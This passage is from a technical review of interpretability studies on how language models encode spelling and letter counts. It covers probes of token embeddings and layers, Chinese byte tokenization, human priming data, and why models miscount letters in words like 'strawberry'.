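NanoGPT beats guessing by 16.7 points, about half of GPT-J's 34. The larger model may learn more from the same clues. Longer training helps, since nanoGPT's accuracy rose from 61.4% at its first saved checkpoint to 66.7% at its last. But GPT-J may also have sources of letter information that a small model can't use. For example, letters are easier to recover from GPT-J's rare tokens, and Sato and Sasano did not investigate why.

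Explicit spellings are the most obvious possible source, since web text contains dictionaries, word lists, spelling lessons and words written out letter by letter. Sato and Sasano acknowledge that they could not fully exclude this source. It cannot explain their evidence for merge rules, because scrambling destroys every explicit spelling. But it could explain the whole-word result, because substitution removes explicit spellings along with the links between form and meaning, and the fall from 61.2% to 50.0% could be due to either. Deciding between them would require a model trained on text without spelled-out words but otherwise unchanged, and neither study trained one.

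The experiments also cover only English text from a single web corpus, and Sato and Sasano don't report repeating their training runs. A gap of 12 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the half-point difference between grouping by the previous and the next letter may well be. Spelling constraints and word endings differ between languages, so their shares could be quite different in Finnish or Hindi. The question would have to be asked differently for Chinese, whose characters aren't made of letters.

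### Tokens made of Chinese bytes

Most Chinese characters contain a semantic radical, a component that hints at the meaning. The characters for "tea" (茶) and "stem" (茎), for instance, share the "grass" radical at the top. UTF-8 stores each character as three bytes, and because the characters are largely ordered by radical, those with the same radical often begin with the same bytes. Haslett calculated in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (2025) that two random characters share a radical about 2% of the time, but two characters with the same first two bytes share one about 84% of the time. Tokenizers that split a character into bytes therefore give the model a clue to its radical, though not a reliable one.

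Haslett asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 whether pairs of characters contain the same radical. He varied separately whether the two characters shared a radical and whether they shared their first token. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, "camel" (骆) and "tailbone" (骶) begin with the same token but have different radicals, "horse" and "bone". He adjusted for the characters' similarity in meaning, measured with vectors that don't depend on bytes.

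| Increase in "yes" answers, in percentage points | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters share a first token | 22 | 54 | 43 |
| Characters share a radical | 57 | 37 | 19 |

All three models showed some knowledge of radicals, which Haslett thinks they learned from text that describes radicals. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were more likely to answer yes to pairs that shared only a token than to pairs that shared only a radical. Their vocabularies have single tokens for more of the common characters than GPT-4's does, so the pairs available for testing them contained rarer characters. The result therefore doesn't show that they are more easily misled by shared tokens than GPT-4.

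A shared first token also raised the models' ratings of similarity in meaning. When Haslett asked for ratings from 1 to 5, without mentioning radicals, the increase was about 0.26 points in GPT-4o and 0.74 in Llama 3.1, again after adjusting for actual similarity and shared radicals.

Splitting a character can also help. GPT-4 recognized a shared radical 98.6% of the time when both characters consisted of three single-byte tokens, but only 21.9% of the time when each was a single token. The single-token characters are much more common, so familiarity would predict the opposite result. GPT-4o showed a similar gap, although Haslett had only 17 pairs with a shared radical for GPT-4o's three-token condition. Adding more whole characters to a vocabulary therefore removes useful pieces as well as misleading ones.

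European words show a weaker version of the effect. Haslett gave the models five words with the same ending and asked which one was unlike the others. In an English example, "fermenting", "professing", "captioning" and "enveloping" all end in the token "ing", while "whimpering" ends in "pering". Across 12 languages, GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose the word with the different final token 34% of the time and Llama 3.1 chose it 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the fifth word had a different suffix, the two OpenAI models chose it over 90% of the time. The token boundary evidently biases the models' judgments, but the suffix matters much more.

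These tests examine the models' answers rather than their vectors, so they show that tokenization affects what the models do but not where the effect arises. Haslett notes that the models could still be using the tokens when they answer, or the shared tokens could have distorted the meanings during training. He tested words and characters in isolation, and expects the effect to be smaller in full sentences.

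### Tokens and human readers

Many tokens correspond to parts of words that matter to people, though some, such as "pering", seem arbitrary. *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient* (Haslett, Chan and Hsiao, 2025) uses data from priming experiments, which measure how much faster people recognize a word after reading a related one. French readers recognized "morphine" in 628 milliseconds on average after "aspirine", and in 690 after "conclusion". GPT-4o and Llama 3 split the related words into " morph" + "ine" and " aspir" + "ine", so both words end in the same token.

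Haslett and colleagues found that, across 17 languages and all four tokenizers they tested, priming was stronger for word pairs with the same final token than for other pairs with equally long shared endings. Shared beginnings helped recognition when they were short and hindered it when they were long, but mainly when the shared beginning was a token.

Word associations in English gave a similar result. When few words are close in meaning to a given word, people more often respond with one that sounds like it, such as "urinal" for "diurnal". Shared tokens predicted this tendency even after the researchers accounted for word frequency, word length and other shared strings. This analysis included only words without prefixes or suffixes, so known word parts can't explain the result.

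The models nevertheless relied too much on shared tokens. GPT-4o's ratings of how closely two words are related correlated at 0.22 with an independent measure of similarity when the words shared no token, but at only 0.05 when they shared one.

BPE merges frequent strings and uses no data about how people read, so frequency is probably the link between tokens and human reading. The priming analysis doesn't control for how common each shared string is, and a common ending such as "-ine" could be familiar to readers for the same reason that it became a token. Tokens would still be useful clues to form and meaning in that case, even if people and models process words differently.

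## Which layers hold a word's spelling

Sato and Sasano probed only token embeddings. A model could also store spellings in the weights of its layers and retrieve them once it has recognized a token. Two studies have looked for letters layer by layer, and their results seem at first to conflict. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, published by Tatsuya Hiraoka and Kentaro Inui in November 2025, traces most letters to the middle and upper layers in a section titled "Embeddings do not Know Characters". A year later, Acharya and colleagues found that about 70% of the letter information at a word's position is already in its token embedding.

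### Spelling one token at a time

Hiraoka and Inui tested four models of about 7 billion parameters, after models of around 3 billion had spelled too poorly in preliminary trials. The four were Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary of 32,000 entries. From each vocabulary they took the tokens made up of a space followed by at least five lower-case letters, which gave them between 6,130 tokens (Amber) and 47,833 (Gemma). They left out words that are split into several tokens, because a split such as token·s reveals the last letter.

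The prompt spells "hello", "world" and "orange" with spaces between the letters, then gives the token to be spelled. A spelling counts as correct only if it matches the token's letters exactly. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly and Amber 58.9%, but each model was tested on its own set of tokens, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

All four models got the first letter right over 94% of the time. Accuracy fell at later positions but stayed above 70% through the fifth letter. Some of this decline may come from the scoring, since a model that skips the second letter will usually get the later positions wrong too. But later letters can also be easier to predict, because the model can use the ones it has already written. After q, u, e and s, the fifth letter of " quest" is easy to guess without any knowledge of the token.

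### Letters in the embedding

To see how much of this ability the embeddings could explain, Hiraoka and Inui trained a separate probe for each of the first five letters. Each probe takes a token embedding and predicts which of the 26 letters is in its position. Kaushal and Mahowald's probes had the easier task of detecting whether a letter occurs anywhere in the token. They could succeed on " token" if its embedding encoded only that the token contains e, k, n, o and t, and not which letter comes third. Hiraoka and Inui used three-layer nonlinear probes because, according to a footnote, a linear probe couldn't extract the letters. They trained on 90% of the tokens and tested on the remaining 10%, rotating the test set ten times.

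In Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the probes identified the first letter over 80% of the time and did worse at each later position. In Amber, they did much worse even on the first letter. The gap between the probes' accuracy and the models' actual spelling accuracy also widened at later positions. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the models rely on the embedding for the first letter and on higher layers for the rest.

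The widening gap exaggerates how much spelling information the embeddings lack. When a model writes the fifth letter, it can use the token and the first four letters, while the probe has only the embedding. A fairer comparison would give the probe the preceding letters too.

The probe scores could be too high, because related tokens such as " select" and " selected" can end up on opposite sides of the split between training and test tokens, which makes the test easier. They could also be too low, because the researchers decided when to stop training from the probe's error on its training tokens, which doesn't prevent overfitting. Overfitting would lower Amber's scores most, since its probes had only about 5,500 training tokens, compared with 43,000 for Gemma. Hiraoka and Inui don't think the smaller sample explains Amber's low scores, because probes on its intermediate layers did reasonably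 well, but those probes had an easier task.

### The breakthrough layer

The probes on later layers read the hidden state just before the letter they predict, rather than the one at the token itself. For the third letter of " token", the prompt ends with the letters t and o, and the probe reads the hidden state at the o, where the model is about to write k. For the first letter, the probe reads the hidden state at the colon between the token and its spelling.

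These probes were moderately accurate in the early layers, less accurate in the middle, and nearly perfect in the upper layers. Hiraoka and Inui call the sharp rise after the dip a "breakthrough" and place it where accuracy for the second and later letters improves most from one layer to the next. It occurs about 45% of the way through Llama 3 8B and later in Gemma. In Amber, the improvement is smaller. The breakthrough stayed at about the same layer when the prompt separated the letters with slashes instead of spaces.

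High probe accuracy in the last layers is expected if the model spells well, because the unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state into the next letter. The rise in accuracy therefore shows at which layer the answer becomes readable at the position where the model will write it, but not where the model got the spelling.

The dip at the first layer in Llama and Gemma is also hard to interpret. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that this layer may disrupt the letter information. But the hidden state at the o contains nothing about the token " token" until attention heads copy something there, so we would expect low accuracy in the first layer.

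### Neurons and attention

Hiraoka and Inui next looked for neurons that contribute to spelling. A neuron here is a single value inside a layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each position separately. To score a neuron *w* with actual value *w̄*, they raised it from zero to *w̄* in 20 steps and added up its effects on the probability *P* of the correct letter:

score(*w*) = (*w̄* / 20) Σₖ ∂*P*/∂*w*, evaluated at *w* = (*k* / 20) *w̄* for *k* = 1 to 20

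The sum approximates the total change in probability. If the model gives the letter k a probability of 0.2 with the neuron at zero and 0.6 with the neuron at its actual value, the sum is about 0.4.

For each letter position, the study kept the neurons that ranked in the top 1% for at least 75% of 1,000 tokens. These neurons were concentrated in the intermediate layers and again near the end of the network. The peak for the first letter tended to be in the intermediate layers, while the peaks for later letters were more prominent near the end. The intermediate peak roughly matched the position of the breakthrough, halfway through Llama 3 8B and later in Gemma.

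A neuron that matters for three quarters of all tokens can't store the spelling of any one of them. The method therefore finds neurons that help with spelling in general and would miss neurons that hold the letters of particular words.

The researchers then switched off the 100 most influential neurons for each position in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell only modestly for the first two positions and more for the third and later ones. Unlike the probes, this is an intervention, so it is evidence that the model uses these neurons. But the researchers didn't compare this with switching off 100 random neurons, and the experiment doesn't show what information the neurons carry.

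Hiraoka and Inui also measured how strongly the positions in the spelling attend to the target token, averaged over all heads in a layer. In three of the four models, all but Amber, this attention peaks at the breakthrough layer. This suggests that the middle layers fetch letters from the token's position. The letters could have been there from the start, or earlier layers could have added them. Hiraoka and Inui can't tell which from their probes, because beyond the embedding they never probed the token's own position.

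### One probe in two places

Acharya and colleagues did read the word's own position. They tested 16 open models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on eleven tasks. Most tasks involve identifying a letter, such as a word's first, last or most frequent letter, the letter at a given position, or the letter before another one. The rest involve word length or letter counts. Each task has about 800 examples, built from common English words of three to nine letters.

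They gave the models the same word in different prompts. One prompt, *The word "cat" appears in this sentence*, contains no question. At "cat", the model has processed only the opening of the sentence and can't be preparing an answer, so the researchers treat whatever a probe finds there as stored with the word. In another prompt, *The last letter of the word "cat" is*, the probe reads the final position, where the model has to answer.

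They trained linear probes at 12 layers, from the embedding to the last layer, and tested each probe only on words outside its training set. They chose the layer for each test group using the other groups, so that a layer wouldn't be picked because it scored well on that group by chance. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from prompts without worked examples.

### The nuisance floor

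Probes can also succeed by using shortcuts, so Acharya and colleagues compare every score with a "nuisance floor", the best accuracy a predictor reaches from the word's length and letter set (which letters occur in it, regardless of order or number). For tasks that ask about a particular letter, the predictor is also given that letter. For "cat", whose letter set is a, c and t, a predictor would probably get the last letter right, because English words end in t much more often than in a or c.

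The floor can reverse a conclusion. In one test with three sentences before the prompt, the probe read the end of the sentence that asks nothing and got the word's last letter right 54.8% of the time. Always giving the most common last letter is right 14.5% of the time, and the same probe reaches 94.5% when the prompt asks the question. By that comparison, half the signal survives without the question:

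(54.8 − 14.5) / (94.5 − 14.5) = 0.50

The probe did no better than a predictor given only a word's length and its set of letters, which scores 55.2%. The result therefore gives no evidence of any other spelling information.

This baseline is demanding because a word's set of letters already gives part of its spelling. An embedding that held only what Kaushal and Mahowald tested for, whether each letter is present, would just match the baseline. To exceed it, an embedding has to hold some information about the order or number of the letters.

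### What the model stores with the word

In the sentence that asks nothing, the probes at the word beat the floor for the first, last and most frequent letter in all 16 models. Acharya and colleagues report these results as margins above the floor. Adding the floor back gives ordinary accuracies, averaged over the models:

| Letter | Nuisance floor | At the word, embedding | At the word, selected layer | At the answer, after the question |
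|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.7% | about 74% | 96.5% | 99.4% |
| Last | 54.7% | about 78% | 86.1% | 90.3% |
| Most frequent | 44.2% | about 58% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

The often-quoted 70% is a share of the margin at the word. The embedding contributes 53% to 56% of that margin for the first letter, 73% for the last letter and 82% for the most frequent letter. The margin for the most frequent letter is only 16.5 points, of which the embedding contributes about 13.5. Although the embedding contains most of the stored signal for this letter, a probe on it is right only about 58% of the time.

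The probes may partly be detecting tokens rather than letters. Acharya and colleagues hold out words but not tokens, which they say could inflate the last-letter result in particular. If "walking" splits into walk·ing and "talking" into talk·ing, a probe trained on one can predict the final g of the other by detecting "ing". The prompts may make such cases more common because the word follows a quotation mark instead of a space, and Land and Meister found that many words that are a single token after a space split into several without one.

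The stored signal doesn't grow reliably with model size. Its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters is 0.47 for the last letter, −0.05 for the most frequent letter and −0.16 for the first. With only 16 models, the last-letter correlation isn't quite significant (*p* = 0.066), but larger models may still store somewhat more about last letters. Kaushal and Mahowald found that larger models trained on more text generally did better, but they also included much smaller models and didn't subtract a letter-set baseline.

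For word length, by contrast, the probes at the word did no better than the floor. The floor for this task uses only the letter set, since length is the answer. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* describes a direction in the embeddings for the number of characters in a token, but a word can have several tokens, and a rough estimate of length isn't enough to name the exact number. With three worked examples in the prompt, the probes at the answer position beat the floor by 38 points. Acharya and colleagues infer that models compute word length when asked instead of reading it from the word.

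### What asking adds

At the answer position, the question adds a signal that does grow with model size. Acharya and colleagues subtracted the probe's accuracy at the end of the neutral sentence from its accuracy after the question, and measured how this difference changes for each tenfold increase in parameters.

| Letter asked for | All layers | First quarter of layers | Second half of layers |
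|---|---|---|---|
| Last | +12.6 points | −1.4 | +16.2 |
| Most frequent | +19.2 points | −0.3 | +20.2 |
| At a given position | +14.0 points | −1.1 | +13.8 |
| Before a given letter | +9.4 points | +0.4 | +9.1 |

All four increases are statistically significant over all layers and over the second half alone, and none is significant over the first quarter. The trend over all layers is about as strong within model families as between them, so it doesn't just reflect differences between developers. The last row is the weakest evidence, because the probes beat the floor after the question in only 3 of the 16 models.

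Letter information also appears early at the answer position, about a tenth of the way through the network. For the last letter, accuracy in the first quarter of the layers averages about 75% regardless of model size. Acharya and colleagues suggest that early attention copies the spelling from the word to the nearby answer position. The distance from the word to the answer position is different in the question and the neutral sentence, which could distort the comparison. But these distances are the same for every model, so they can't explain a trend with size.

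A word's last letter can be easier to read at the answer position than at the word itself. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the last-letter probe beats the floor by 43.4 points at the answer and 34.4 at the word. In the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it beats the floor by 25.7 points at the answer and 30.7 at the word.

Most of the added signal is specific to the question. When the researchers probed for the last letter, 70% of the full effect required asking about the last letter. Another 22% came from any prompt that calls for an answer, and 8% came from asking a different question about the word's characters. When they probed for the most frequent letter, asking a different question produced 38% of the effect.

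### Count tasks and planned tests

The nuisance floor proved most useful for the counting tasks. Acharya and colleagues first asked how often a given letter occurs in a word and sampled similar numbers of examples for each answer. With three worked examples in the prompt, the probes beat the floor in only 2 of 16 models. Sampling this way had made the answers predictable from word length, because only fairly long words can contain the same letter three times. Length alone gave the right count 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always guessing the most common answer.

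Even with the lengths matched, the letter in the question was enough to predict the count 46% of the time, because about half the examples with three occurrences asked about e. The number of repeated letters in the word was enough to predict it 59% of the time, because a word without repeats can only have a count of one.

The final version uses only words whose length exceeds their number of different letters by two. For example, "little", "letter" and "degree" each have six letters, four of them different, but they contain one, two and three e's. The researchers also chose the letters in the questions so that they no longer predicted the count. The floor fell to 40.4%, and the probes beat it in all 16 models without worked examples and in 14 with three examples.

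These count signals don't follow the pattern of the letter tasks. About half of the margin above the floor remains when the prompt contains no question, and the effect of adding the question doesn't grow significantly with model size. Acharya and colleagues also rebuilt a task that involves counting the different letters in a word, with similar results. The growing late signal therefore appears in four tasks about letters, but not in every task that depends on spelling.

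The researchers wrote down criteria for their main claims before collecting data. They required the stored signal to exceed the floor in at least 12 of 16 models, and it did in all 16. They also predicted that the gap between the answer position and the word would grow with model size. This held for the last letter and the most frequent letter but not for the first letter, which was already near 100% at the answer position in every model.

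When a question came before the word, the last letter was easier to read at the word itself in all 16 models, as if they had begun preparing the answer. In another planned test, the researchers checked this by comparing *The last letter of the word "cat" is* with *In the word "cat", the last letter is*. Placing the question first helped in only 11 models, one short of the 12 they had required. The test passed for the most frequent letter, where the question helped in 15 models. But merely changing the opening from "The word" to "In the word" shifted the last-letter score by 4.1 points, about twice the effect of placing the question first and more than twice the limit they had set for this control. They therefore withdrew the claim.

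Word length may be an exception. Asking about length before showing the word raised the score at the word in every model, by 8.9 points on average, compared with 6.3 points for the change of opening. The planned criteria didn't cover this task, so the result is only a lead for a later study.

A further claim, that larger models make better use of the spelling information they encode, failed its planned test. With three worked examples in the prompt, the last-letter probe beat the models' own answers by 42 points in the three smallest models and by 1 point in the three largest. But the probe was already right 99% to 100% of the time in the largest models, so the gap had to shrink as their answers improved. On a scale that stretches differences near 100%, the gap's correlation with model size was too weak to meet the test's criterion.

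### Do embeddings know characters?

The two studies overlap less than their headlines suggest.

| | Hiraoka and Inui | Acharya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Single tokens of at least five letters | Words of three to nine letters, in one or more tokens |
| Letters probed at the token or word | First to fifth | First, last and most frequent |
| Training set | About 5,500 to 43,000 tokens | About 530 words per probe |
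| Probe | Nonlinear | Linear |
| Measure | Accuracy | Accuracy above the nuisance floor |
| Compared with | The model's own spelling | The signal at the word in the selected layer |

The two studies agree fairly well on the first letter. Hiraoka and Inui's probes are over 80% accurate on the embeddings of three models, and the comparable figure from Acharya and colleagues is about 74%. The lower figure is unsurprising because their probes are simpler and had far fewer training examples.

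The 53% to 56% share for the first letter is consistent with Hiraoka and Inui's finding that embeddings encode this letter best, because it is a share of a larger margin. Above the floor, the embedding contributes about 28 points for the first letter, compared with 23 for the last and 14 for the most frequent. Later layers can also add more when a word has several tokens. For the first letter, the probe reads an average over all the tokens, but only the first token's embedding directly reflects the letter. Later layers can carry that information to the other tokens.

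The real disagreement is about letters in the middle of a word, where Hiraoka and Inui found the embeddings weakest. When Acharya and colleagues asked for the letter at a given position in a word, they probed for it only at the end of the prompt, so they have no measurement of middle letters at the word itself. The last letter is a poor substitute because it can often be guessed from grammar, like the s of plurals and the y of adverbs. Their 70% therefore doesn't measure how much of a word's whole spelling is in the embedding.

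Hiraoka and Inui's heading "Embeddings do not know characters" is too strong. Over 80% accuracy on the first letter of held-out tokens is far above guessing, even though related tokens may have helped. Under that heading, Hiraoka and Inui claim only that embeddings don't encode the full sequence of letters. That fits both sets of results, although a probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent.

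### Why linear probes failed in one study

Hiraoka and Inui mention the failure of linear probes only in a footnote and give no scores, so it is unclear whether the probes failed completely or only did worse than nonlinear ones. Too little data probably isn't the cause, since Hiraoka and Inui had at least ten times as many training examples as Acharya and colleagues. Choosing among 26 letters isn't the cause either, because Acharya and colleagues' first-letter probes also choose among 26.

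The scale of the inputs may explain the difference. Acharya and colleagues standardized them, rescaling each value to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Hiraoka and Inui don't mention doing so. Raw embedding values can be tiny. GPT-J's embeddings have 4,096 values and a length of about 2, so a typical value is about 2/√4,096, or 0.03. A linear probe needs large weights to turn such small inputs into confident predictions, and the first-letter probes that MW and JB trained on GPT-J had vectors with an average length of 121. If training stops before the weights have grown that much, the probe can appear to fail even though a direction that would work exists. A probe with several layers can amplify its inputs in stages. This explanation is a guess, but rescaling the embeddings and repeating the linear probes would test it.

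The studies that succeeded used easier tests in some respects. MW and JB don't describe any held-out tokens, and Acharya and colleagues allowed tokens to recur across different words. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on tokens the probes hadn't been trained on. The probes predicted how often a letter occurs in a token and were over 90% accurate in the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B. Linear probes can thus recover some letter information from unseen tokens, though these scores aren't controlled for token length and don't measure letter order.

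### New information or a new format

A linear probe's accuracy can rise from one layer to the next without any gain in information, because the later layer may only put existing information into a form the probe can use. Suppose a hidden state has two values, each either 1 or −1, and a word ends in s exactly when the two values are equal. No linear probe can classify all four combinations correctly. If a later layer multiplies the two values and stores the product as a third value, a linear probe can classify every word correctly, because the product is 1 for words that end in s and −1 for all others.

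Acharya and colleagues explicitly leave this possibility open. The late signal in larger models could come from new computation, from combining information spread over a word's tokens, or from reformatting. They make no causal claim and ran no intervention to test whether models use either signal. They also didn't try nonlinear probes at the word, which might have found more spelling information there and made the late layers seem less important.

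Hiraoka and Inui's nonlinear probes are less sensitive to format, but they switch from the token's embedding to the positions of the written letters. The missing experiment would combine the two designs by training nonlinear probes for each letter at the token's own position in every layer and testing them on unseen, unrelated tokens. If accuracy for the fourth and fifth letters rose well before the breakthrough, the early layers would be adding spelling information to the token, or at least making it easier to extract, before the middle layers retrieve it. To test whether the model then uses this information, one could replace the token's hidden state at a given layer with another token's and check which word the model spells.

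## Spelling a word versus counting its letters

Language models became notorious for answering that "strawberry" contains two r's. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives the typical split of the word as st·raw·berry, so its three tokens contain zero, one and two r's. To answer directly, a model has to do four things:

1. Retrieve the letters of each token.
2. Match them with the letter in the question.
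3. Add up the matches, 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.
4. Turn the total into the token "3".

Tokenization makes the retrieval harder, because the model receives three numbers instead of ten letters. It also makes the matching harder. Kaushal and Mahowald's probes could tell whether a token contains an r, but "berry" contains two, and a model that knows only that the letter is present will undercount. Adding up the matches and writing the number don't depend on tokenization, since a model that counts the apples in a list has to do both even if every "apple" is a single token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a language model that tracks the number of characters in a line of text, so language models can keep at least some counts.

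The common explanation is that models miscount letters because they receive text as tokens rather than letters. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025), which traces how character-level skills emerge during training, calls tokenization a "fundamental limitation" behind these failures. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang) also attributes them to tokenization. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) mentions a theoretical alternative, that a model's size limits how many letters it can count, but notes that many current models are larger than they would need to be.

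### Scores on letter questions

An early benchmark, CUTE (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024), tested models on spelling and on tasks that change or compare letters, mostly using common single-token words. Acharya and colleagues summarize it as finding that models can spell their tokens but often fail to use the spelling to manipulate text.

Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models on a much larger scale in *CharBench*. They sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters, balanced by length, and told the models to answer with only a number, which rules out written reasoning. Character positions start at 0.

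| Question | Example | Average | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a letter occur? | s in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| How many different letters are there? | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Where does a letter first occur? | e in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Where does it last occur? | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The strawberry question is thus the easiest of the four. To see what makes counting letters hard, Uzan and Pinter correlated correct answers with properties of the words. On average, correctness had a correlation of −0.31 with the true count, −0.21 with word length and only −0.05 with the number of tokens. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the number of tokens was practically zero (0.01).

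The correlation with the true count may be weak evidence about how models count. A model that always answers "1" is right whenever the letter occurs once and wrong otherwise, so the true count would predict its errors perfectly. Uzan and Pinter did find that models tend to undercount. They don't describe balancing the answers, and most letters in a short word occur only once, so such a model could score well. Mistral-7B is a likely example, with 71.7% accuracy and the strongest correlation with the true count (−0.53). When Datta and colleagues used equal numbers of questions with the answers 1, 2 and 3, their models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. These models were smaller than most in CharBench, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

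A similar shortcut may explain some answers about how many distinct letters a word has. Several models did much better when a larger share of a word's letters were distinct, with correlations above 0.64. If no letter repeats, the number of distinct letters equals the word's length, so these models may have given the length instead.

Tokenization matters more for questions about a letter's position. GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions correlated most strongly with the length of the token containing the letter (about −0.25). It tended to misplace letters more often in longer tokens.

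All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows screenshots from November 2025 in which the leading models answer the original strawberry question correctly but make mistakes on variants of it. Gemini, for example, answered incorrectly when the question included an extra r in "strawberry" and a distracting remark in parentheses. The paper also presents evidence that developers trained recent models on the original question, so a correct answer to it is now weak evidence that a model can count letters. The screenshots are selected examples, and there seem to be no public scores on a comparable benchmark for the frontier models of 2026, with or without reasoning.

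### Giving the model separate letters

Hidden letters are probably not the only reason models miscount them, since a model can spell well and still count poorly. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*. In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) asked nine models how often a letter occurs in each of 500 English words, and their Llama 3 model was right only 34.6% of the time. GPT-4o scored 82.4% and the other open models between 27.2% and 60.8%. The two studies used different words, and many of Xu and Ma's may consist of several tokens, but the choice of words is unlikely to explain the 60-point gap between the Llama 3 results.

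A model that spells a word writes one letter at a time and can use the letters it has already written. To count letters without writing anything, it needs all the relevant ones at once. Accurate spelling therefore shows that the model can retrieve the letters, but not that it can retrieve them all in a single pass.

Xu and Ma removed the need for retrieval by changing the tokenization so that each letter of the word entered the model as its own token. The models did about as well as before or worse. Separating the letters with dashes, spaces or commas didn't reliably help either. They conclude that tokenization is not the cause.

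Xu and Ma's experiment shows that separating the letters isn't enough for a correct count, but tokenization may still have an effect. Uzan and Pinter object that separating letters makes the input longer and unlike the text the models were trained on, which could cancel out the benefit of making the letters visible. Xu and Ma partly answer this, because the same models could still judge whether a film review was positive when its words were written letter by letter, with only a small loss of accuracy. But a few recognizable words can reveal a reviewer's opinion, while a count requires every letter.

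*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) found that even when letters were separate tokens, models counted rare letters better than common ones, by 6% to 12%. In one test with strings of 80 to 100 letters, they counted z correctly 14.5% of the time and e 8.4% of the time. The paper suggests this is because the embeddings of rare letters contain less other information that could interfere with the count.

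Training experiments suggest that tokenization contributes to these failures. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *StochasTok*, call it a key factor. They varied how the tokenizer split the same text during pretraining and report that the resulting models captured more detail about spelling. In a smaller experiment, Kaushal and Mahowald likewise found that a little random splitting added letter information to the embeddings.

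### Correct counts that don't reach the output

Datta and colleagues looked for the correct count inside models that miscount a letter in a word. In most layers, their probes predicted the count from the word's last token with over 80% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, but the probes could often still recover the count when the model answered incorrectly.

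These accuracies probably overstate how well the models count. For each letter, the researchers included words without it, plus any higher count for which they had 1,000 words. For a letter like q, that probably leaves only zero and one, so the probe only has to detect whether the letter is present. They also used no control task, so some of the accuracy may come from shortcuts such as word length. Acharya and colleagues still found some count information after removing such shortcuts.

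Datta and colleagues then used the "logit lens", which applies the unembedding matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers were skipped. At each layer they measured

gap = *P*(the model's final answer) − *P*(correct answer)

and found that the gap grew mainly in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points and its feed-forward network another 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last feed-forward network added 7.5 points and the attention heads almost nothing. The researchers describe these components as suppressing the correct answer.

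But they measured the gap only on questions the model got wrong, where it has to be positive at the last layer. Suppose an early layer gives both "1" and the correct "2" a probability of 0.01, and the last layer gives them 0.55 and 0.35. The gap grows from 0 to 0.20 even though the correct answer has become 35 times as likely. The measurements show where the wrong answer becomes more likely than the correct one, which could happen without any suppression.

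They also intervened by copying the output of individual components from one prompt into another with a different word or letter. Most attention heads had little effect, and none clearly specialized in carrying letters to the answer. One head in Qwen's last layer lowered the preference for the correct answer by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two prompts. This is some causal evidence of suppression, but in their main experiments they didn't switch off the late components to see whether the correct answer returned.

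### A count direction at a right angle to the digits

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation. Most of its tests involve counting the objects of one kind, such as cats, that a passage mentions, but Garcia also tested letter counting. In Qwen3-8B, linear probes explained over 99% of the variation in the number of objects. The direction *w* that they found is nearly perpendicular to the unembedding rows of the digits. At every layer, the average cosine similarity was at most 0.032 in magnitude, compared with about 0.013 for random directions.

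If the final hidden state moves a distance *a* along *w*, the score of digit *j* changes by

Δ*s*ⱼ = *a* ‖*u*ⱼ‖ cos(*w*, *u*ⱼ)

The digits' rows have an average length of 1.455, so with a cosine similarity of 0.032, a move of 10 along *w* changes a digit's score by less than 0.5. A count stored along *w* would therefore hardly affect which digit scores highest.

Yet the same geometry occurs when the model counts well. On more natural passages, Qwen3-8B chose the correct digit 88.7% of the time, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.015. A near-right angle can't by itself explain the failures, since the model evidently has another way to get the count to the output.

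Garcia retrained only the unembedding rows for the digits 1 to 9. The results below are based on which of the nine digits gets the highest score.

| Task | Original model | Digit rows retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in a passage | 13.7% | 60.7% |
| Letters | 49.3% | 98.0% |
| Items in a list | 57.7% | 99.2% |
| Addition | 93.3% | 100.0% |

The letter result shows that the hidden state at the answer position contains enough information to predict the count. But the retrained rows are in effect a linear probe inside the model, so their success doesn't show how the original model uses that information. The repair also fails in ordinary use, since the model's accuracy at counting objects was 0% when it could write any token.

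Training small additions to the attention weights worked better. The model then wrote the correct answer 86.5% of the time when counting objects and 100% of the time when adding, but only 51.2% of the time when counting letters.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested more directly whether models use such a direction. Setting the hidden state to a different value along the count direction did not change the answers of six models.

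### Miscounting whole words

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave models a counting task that doesn't require retrieving letters. The prompt repeats "apple" ten times, with one token per word, and asks for the count. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Models can therefore miscount even when each item to be counted is a separate token.

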